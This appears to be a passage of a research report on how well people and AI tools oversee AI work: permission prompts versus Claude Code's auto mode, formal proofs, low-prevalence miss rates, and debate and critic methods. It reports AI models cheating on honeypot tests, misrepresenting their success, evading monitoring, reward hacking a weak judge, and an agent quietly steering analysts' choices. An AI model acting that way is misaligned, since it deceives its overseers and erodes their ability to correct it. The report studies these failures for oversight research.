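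Another remedy is to measure how awareness changes behaviour. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, meaning the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to influence something it did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know to trust the results less but cannot adjust them for the effect.

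The honeypot tests also show how people who check an AI judge too quickly can overturn a correct verdict. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of the environments, and peralice at first skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating and took them for false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which changed what its solution did.

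### Proofs that nobody needs to read

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has a certain property, so it doesn't need an AI judge. Someone states the property in a precise language, an AI system writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the system try again. Experts have to trust the checker, but its code is short, and they can examine it once and then use it for every proof.

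Automated auditing lets people rely on proofs that are far too long to read. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in the language Lean, and a computer checked it. Reading the proof at one line per second, day and night, would take five months, but a mathematician who wants to know what it establishes only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. By November a newer model had formalised the theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

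In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the same approach on software that people already rely on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the researchers turned each test's expected result into the formal property that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them.

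A proof of this kind gives much stronger assurance than a clean testing record. After a million random inputs without a crash, the rate could still be as high as three crashes per million by the rule of three, and an attacker will look for the inputs that cause them. Even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, too many for a fuzz test to try, but the proof covers all of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

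OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. Either amount is too much for people to review line by line. Human readers cover almost none of it, yet for this one property the assurance is better than any amount of reading could provide.

### Proving the wrong thing

Some parts of the work still need human review. Keles lists the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. In the Anthropic and Theorem project, people have to trust a mathematical description of the RISC-V processor and another of how Linux runs a program. They don't have to trust the compiler, because the researchers proved facts about the compiled program.

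The guarantee is also narrow. It applies only to single-threaded programs and to the 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call the libraries. OpenNET notes that it doesn't cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware. A library that returned only wrong results would still satisfy the property if it never crashed.

An independent test of another verified program also found two bugs, both outside the part that had been proved. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* recounts how ten AI agents built a version of the compression software zlib and proved it correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which revealed no memory errors in the program itself. At least one of the two bugs was in the runtime, the supporting software that a Lean program needs in order to run.

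A proof checker will also accept a valid proof of something useless. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the formal property requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the share of programs that pass verification can be a misleading measure.

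One study reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and tried it on simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result had to be, so at most 5.3% came with a proof of any stated property of their results. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to a separately written specification. The other 98.1% may still be correct. The method's instructions had not asked for formal statements of the result, and a useful one can appear without referring to a specification.

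Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a specification. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the verification tools were sound, the specifications for the failing programs did not fully describe what those programs were supposed to do.

### Where the human work goes

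People who use these methods report that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to specifying what must be proved. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct says the proofs were convenient because a wrong one fails the check, but writing the trusted definitions was harder. The effort exposed a technical error in 30 pages of the company's own mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying so, but the failed tests in *Verified but Vacuous* support them.

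The available reviewers may also be unable to keep up with this work. Keles points out that well-known verified systems of the past had bugs even after extensive peer review, though the review gave outsiders a reason to believe that the systems' properties were worth proving. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. If so, most of it will never get that kind of review.

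Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes a way around this limit. People write and check one program that generates the specifications for a whole class of tasks, so the human work stays constant as the number of tasks grows. A team that spends three minutes reviewing each of 1,000 components uses 50 hours. It could spend those hours on the generator instead, examine it far more thoroughly than it did each component, and add another 1,000 components without further review. However, a mistake in the generator would affect every component, and the method works only for tasks whose specifications follow a common pattern.

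The insurance team could combine these methods. Its engineers might prove that the program which inserts the payment amount into a reply always copies it correctly from the claim file. Reviewers could then safely stop comparing the two numbers. If that comparison took one of the three minutes they spend on each draft, the team would save about 67 hours on 4,000 drafts. The proof would not help if the amount in the claim file was wrong or a customer had sent a forged receipt, so someone would still have to check the file against outside evidence.

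The fairness of a refusal and the clarity of an explanation are much harder to express as formal properties. An AI judge could check every draft for these qualities and send the doubtful ones to a person. That might save time overall, but people would still have to review those drafts and label a random sample of the rest to measure how often the judge misses a problem.

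## How well do people catch rare errors in AI work?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. So as an AI system improves, its reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes, although fewer mistakes may get through in total. In a 2026 experiment with an AI coding agent, paid testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them.

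### Why attention falls as systems improve

A reviewer who has seen a long run of good outputs has reason to expect another. Suppose the reviewer starts out knowing nothing about the system and considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n good outputs and no bad ones, the chance that the next output is bad is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an error in the next output at 8% after ten good outputs, 2% after 50 and 0.2% after 500. A reviewer who pays less attention as this estimate falls is responding sensibly to the evidence if the outputs really were good, but a reviewer who missed several errors will feel just as confident.

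Checking also costs time. For the reviewer, a check is worth making only if

error rate × hit rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and the reviewer spends two hours repairing each error that escapes. Checking saves the reviewer time as long as more than about 1% of outputs are wrong. If each escaped error instead takes up a total of 200 hours across everyone affected, checking saves time overall at error rates down to about 0.01%. Between those two rates, a reviewer who considers only their own time will stop checking while the organisation still needs them to check.

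In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with worse AI, so the loss of effort outweighed the improvement in the tool. Improving the AI need not always have this effect. A lapse in effort does most harm when an AI system is good enough to trust but still wrong often enough for a careful person to improve on it.

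Skill doesn't reliably protect people from this. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid, though six people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial baggage images for target objects. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed about 7% of the targets. When 1% did, they missed about 30%, a fourfold increase that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

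The volunteers' hit rate falls from 93% to 70% when targets become rare, but they also miss far fewer targets in total. Among 1,000 images, they would miss 35 targets if 500 were present and three if ten were present. A better AI system would let more errors through only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the error rate fell. In this experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while the number of targets fell fiftyfold.

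The total can still hide a problem if an AI system improves mainly on minor errors. Suppose an old system makes 100 minor errors and five serious ones in 1,000 outputs, and a new one makes five of each. Reviewers now see errors in 1% of outputs instead of about 10%. If they become less watchful as a result, they will miss more of the five serious errors than before, even though the new system makes far fewer errors overall.

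People's chance of spotting a target also depends on how often that kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare items were different objects, so some may have been harder to recognise. Still, an insurance reviewer who regularly corrects wrong dates could easily overlook the one draft in 2,000 that cites a cancelled policy.

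Serious faults in AI work can be about as rare as the targets in these experiments. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. If every session contained 50 actions and each affected session had one harmful action, a person reviewing every action would see a harmful one about once in 2,500 actions.

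### Reluctance or wandering minds

Much of the laboratory evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people can still recognise them but become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

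Suppose Wolfe's volunteers had a false-alarm rate of 2% when targets were common. If they became more reluctant to report targets as targets became rare, but no less able to detect them, their false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.13% as their miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. A manager might welcome the drop in false alarms as a sign of better reviewing.

The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. But they found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often than common ones.

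*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses these lapses accounted for much of the tendency to miss rare targets more often.

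Some of the evidence fits that account poorly. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a T, but not clearly more after displays without one. Participants didn't know which kind of display was coming, so boredom should have affected both. Mind wandering was also associated with more false alarms, whereas people who look for rare targets usually raise fewer. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably affects people both directly and by making their minds wander. The distinction matters to an organisation because new instructions might correct reluctance but would do little to reduce boredom.

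How far these findings apply to AI review may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every image whether they had answered correctly. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect on them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A claims reviewer who did this would start rejecting drafts for wording they used to accept, so the override rate could stay high even as the system improved.

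Researchers have found it hard to make people better at catching rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not raise the hit rate above that of two readers.

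Some misses come from habit, because people who give the same answer hundreds of times may give it before they finish looking. In one set of experiments, people caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their previous answer. An organisation could give reviewers the same chance by delaying each approved action for a few seconds, but the delay would not help people who had never looked.

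Another approach is to give people fewer items to review, with a higher proportion of problems among them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that ranks suspicious emails for security analysts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as those without it, partly because of the ranking. The agent also explained its verdicts, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of making threats less rare in the queue.

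### One dangerous command per session

A coding agent that asks for permission at every step makes its user review a long run of mostly safe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue. In auto mode, the company's alternative, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment that supported making auto mode the default in August 2026.

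A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode judged the same commands, with these results:

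| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands, but they caught six. Using both checks together would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

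Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline fits the rule of succession, since a tester who has seen 50 safe prompts has good reason to expect another. Tiredness would produce the same pattern. Differences in the people or tasks in the longer sessions might too, since Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random.

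Similarly, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode therefore replaced a human check that many users had already partly removed.

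If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, so a 97% approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. The experiment also measured the hit rate, which is the share of harmful commands that testers refused. If testers refused harmless commands 3% of the time, roughly as often as users refuse prompts in general, their d′, the measure of skill, would be about 0.8, far below the 2.9 of the hypothetical reviewer who caught 80% of errors. A tester who read one prompt in seven properly and approved the rest unread would have a similar hit rate, so the low score may reflect inattention more than ignorance.

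The 39% measures how often users override plans, not how often they catch bad ones, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want. It does suggest that people engage more with a single decision about the direction of the work than with dozens of small ones. Organisations might therefore keep people more involved by asking them about plans than by asking them about commands.

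### How far the permission study reaches

The true hit rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more alert than usual, and every session contained a dangerous command, while a real developer might go weeks without one.

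Anthropic was evaluating its own product, auto mode, and used the result to justify making it the default. The experiment compared auto mode with people who click through prompts while doing other work. It did not test an experienced engineer who is asked to examine 20 doubtful commands and given time to do it. That engineer might do better than auto mode, though no company could have every command reviewed that carefully.

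Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since developers get work done with it. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

The company's second comparison is weaker. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to the two modes at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did.

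Flagging can also create a difference between the modes' rates. Suppose each mode produced 60 seriously harmful sessions and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto sessions overall, the harmful sessions would make up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions but only 2.4% of flagged auto sessions. To compare the modes, readers would need the share of all sessions, flagged or not, that were seriously harmful.

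Outside tests of the automated check had mixed results. Firms commissioned by Anthropic found that the check resisted one kind of attack well but had some weaknesses, which Anthropic then reduced. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous cases and found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points to the 11% that it missed and wants more independent confirmation.

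These objections cast more doubt on auto mode's 89% than on the result for people. The testers' hit rate would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode, and the finding that 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command does not depend on the classifier.

### Decisions with no single right answer

A reviewer can pay attention and still contribute little independent judgement. In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of 50 professional analysts who worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They estimated the benefit of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand it or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that the researchers studied:

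| Decision | One defensible option | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust the levels for other differences | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Each farm equally |
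| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that, unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

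Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent opposed it. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured determined the participant's choice in 72% of decisions, and participants would have made the same choice either way in the other 28%.

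The agent's lean on the final recommendation shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found that the leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated. If the result replicates, an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even when the person makes the final choice.

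Participants rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so simple inattention doesn't explain this well. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents, who relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did but largely denied it.

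The agent often spoke first, which may explain part of the effect. In 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But speaking first does not explain the whole effect, because participants who had already taken a position switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

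Ordinary error counts would record none of this, because if both options are defensible, accepting either is neither a hit nor a miss. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes there is a correct answer by which to judge whether people rely on a machine too much or too little. Without a correct answer, a second expert could check every line of the analysis and correctly report no errors.

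The insurance team could face the same problem with an unclear clause about water damage. Suppose the clause can reasonably be read strictly or generously, and the AI system always drafts replies that follow the strict reading. Reviewers who accept these drafts make no mistakes, and they may be excellent at catching wrong amounts and dates. But the drafts still determine how the company treats thousands of customers, while the company believes its staff decide this.

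Such choices can change results substantially. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed data from 100 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their numerical results were very close to the original ones. Readers could see from this disagreement how much each finding depended on the analyst.

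Relying on a single AI model could hide that uncertainty. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 100 analysts used this agent and mostly accepted its suggestions, their reports would agree far more often than those of 100 independent analysts. A reader might take that agreement as strong evidence when it mostly results from using the same model.

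The trial has important limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, the data were synthetic, and there was only one task. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience. Specialists working on familiar questions might defer less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

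It may also be reasonable to defer to the agent when two options are equally good, since the analyst saves time and makes no error. Herdagdelen and colleagues cannot tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, the analyst's signature is weak evidence that someone weighed the alternatives, even though organisations often ask for a signature to show that someone did.

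### Whether to remove a check that catches little

Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a company's developers answer 100,000 permission prompts at five seconds each. They would spend about 139 hours and, if they caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, stop one or two of the ten. Auto mode would stop about nine if it performed as well as it did in the experiment. Replacing the prompts with auto mode would then count as efficient oversight for this kind of command.

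If the company removed the prompts without replacing them, it would lose little protection, because the prompts provided little. The hit rate that justifies removing them also shows that earlier approvals gave weak assurance. If the company had believed its developers missed 10% of dangerous commands when they really missed 86%, it would have underestimated its overall risk by a factor of more than eight under the auditor's risk model. It may need to re-examine previously approved actions, especially any that could still do harm.

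A low hit rate can also be a reason to fix a check. When mistakes would be severe and decisions are few, a company could ask for approval less often, give the reviewer more time and require a reason for each decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment as long as the review doesn't come after fifty other prompts in a long session.

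For judgement calls, the remedy has to come before the reviewer sees the agent's recommendation. A reviewer who has already written down a preferred option has something to compare it with. Herdagdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the reviewer's view first. This takes time, so according to KIberblick, they advise teams to identify which decisions really need independent human judgement and set aside time for those.

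## Can AI systems help people judge work beyond their own ability?

AI help has made people more accurate in several experiments, but the gains depend heavily on what the AI system shows them. In a fact-checking study where people judged only 15% of the items, the combined verdicts were more accurate than those of the people or the AI system alone. Debates between AI systems have also helped people, though many still chose the wrong answer.

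A tester who approved a dangerous command could probably have noticed the danger by reading it, but some work is too hard for its reviewer even with full attention. A claims reviewer can read every page of an engineer's report on a cracked wall and still not know whether the calculations are right. Scalable oversight covers methods that use AI to help people judge such work. The aim is to get more from each hour of human review, so a team may spend as long on review as before and catch errors it used to miss.

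The person keeps a different job in each method:

| Method | What AI systems do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | List possible flaws in a piece of work | Decides which flaws are real and how much they matter |
| Routing by confidence | Judge every item and estimate how sure they are | Judges the items on which the system is unsure |
| Debate | Argue for opposing answers | Decides who is right, ideally by checking one disputed point |
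| Recursive decomposition | Split a task into ever smaller parts | Checks the parts and how they fit together |

### Asking for a list of flaws

A critic model reads a piece of work and comments on the passages it considers faulty, so the reviewer can check specific problems instead of searching for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, CriticGPT, at OpenAI. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew where those bugs were. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, though these reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

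Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did without them but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so in this experiment the people mainly reduced false alarms and added little to the number of bugs caught.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates how much critiques help a reviewer, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than the rest. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique.

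If the critique is also too hard to judge, another model can criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this helps because people are often better at comparing two assessments than at grading work from scratch. The claims reviewer may be unable to assess the engineer's report but may still see that an objection to it misquotes a measurement.

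### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested several kinds of help for human raters. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while paid raters without help judged 75.1% correctly individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

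The fact-checker had low confidence on 280 sentences. It was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Letting people decide those 280 raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same data.

They then gave other groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the unsure sentences:

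| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Seeing the verdict helped people when it was right but misled them when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this risk of raters deferring to a persuasive answer. Showing only the evidence left more of the judgement to the rater. With evidence and a majority vote on the uncertain sentences, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

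This made much better use of people's time. At the speeds the study recorded, five or six raters per sentence would need about 420 hours for the whole set, but only about 100 for the 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. However, the fact-checker was also confident but wrong on roughly 125 sentences. Routing by confidence would send none of these to reviewers, and they make up about three quarters of the errors that remained. An organisation therefore still needs to check a sample of the confident verdicts.

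The benefit also faded. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% among raters from the same pool. Evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the unsure sentences, and the fullest form of help, which included verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate. A company that tests an AI assistant on new reviewers therefore can't assume it will still help them once they have more practice.

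### How a debate narrows a dispute

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides between them. A good debate can reduce a large question to one the judge can settle. Suppose the insurance claim file for a flood-damaged shop runs to 300 pages. System A argues that the insurer owes £82,000, and system B argues for £70,000.

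1. A divides its total into £54,000 for repairs and £33,000 for stock, minus the £5,000 that the customer must pay. B disputes only the stock.
2. A divides the stock into £9,000 of furniture, £12,000 of clothing and £12,000 of electronics. B disputes only the electronics.
3. B argues that the electronics arrived after the flood. A argues that they were already in the shop.
4. The judge asks the courier for the delivery date, learns that it was two days after the flood, and decides for B.

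The judge has checked one date instead of 300 pages. If each step divides the disputed part into ten, three steps are enough to find one item among 1,000. When A's total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, and B can win by naming it. When the total is right, B has to attack a correct part and will lose if the judge checks it properly.

The method depends on B knowing where the error is. Both systems accepted the £54,000 for repairs, so nobody examined it, and a mistake they shared would have passed. The judge must also be able to settle the last point, preferably with evidence that neither debater controls. Some arguments cannot be narrowed this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites theoretical work on obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but difficult for a judge to evaluate.

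### What debate experiments have found

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. This shows that debaters can give a judge useful evidence, but the judge may need little help with the reasoning itself. When Kenton and others removed this advantage the same year, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

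Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the best recent test with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on little-known scientific and technical topics. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

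| Method | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, assigned the true or false side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many people, but 42% of single judges still chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, since participants in that version had already reached 63.0% before they talked. Confidence was more useful, because judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, though they gave only 28% of the judgements. An organisation could act on those confident judgements and send the rest to a specialist.

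The single adviser is a weak comparison. If an adviser argued for the false side half the time, a person who always believed it would be right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that such baselines can induce automation bias, which would make debate look better than it is. A stricter test would give the comparison group the same time with a search engine. Jain and colleagues came close to this when they showed some raters a one-round debate in which the fact-checker argued for both verdicts. These raters did no better than those without help and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence.

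When AI systems act as judges, debate helps some models and hurts others. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on coding and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The rate at which these judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so a full debate may be unnecessary on such tasks.

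Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model learns from a judge's verdicts over many rounds and can discover the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while the share of correct answers fell. Anyone watching only the approval rate would have seen steady improvement. The researchers could see that oversight was eroding only because they had the correct answers.

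When the researchers added a critic that tried to expose mistakes, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. But the researchers first had to limit the length of the critiques. In early runs the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. People designed the contest and noticed when it went wrong.

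### Splitting a task into checkable parts

In recursive decomposition, an AI system takes a task that is too large for a person to check and splits it into parts, then keeps splitting any part that is still too hard until a person can check each one. It then combines the answers. For the engineer's report, one person might compare the crack measurements with photographs, another might check the soil data against a public survey, and software might redo the arithmetic.

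Small misses add up. Suppose an analysis has 200 parts, 2% of parts are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that any given part contains an undetected error is only 0.2%, but the chance that the whole analysis contains none is

(1 − 0.002)^200 ≈ 67%

One analysis in three would therefore still contain an error. The way the work is split can also be wrong. If one reviewer confirms the repair costs and another confirms the value of the stock, both can be right while the total exceeds the policy's limit. Somebody has to check how the parts fit together, which may be what no single person understands.

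The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study split each sentence into separate claims before searching for evidence. The only help that significantly improved accuracy was showing just the evidence, without the claim-by-claim reasoning. Splitting the sentences may have helped the AI system find that evidence, but the result does not show that people judge better when they check each claim themselves.

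### As the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. AI models played both sides of four games, and the researchers gave them Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use. A player who is 400 points behind an opponent has an expected score of

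1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%

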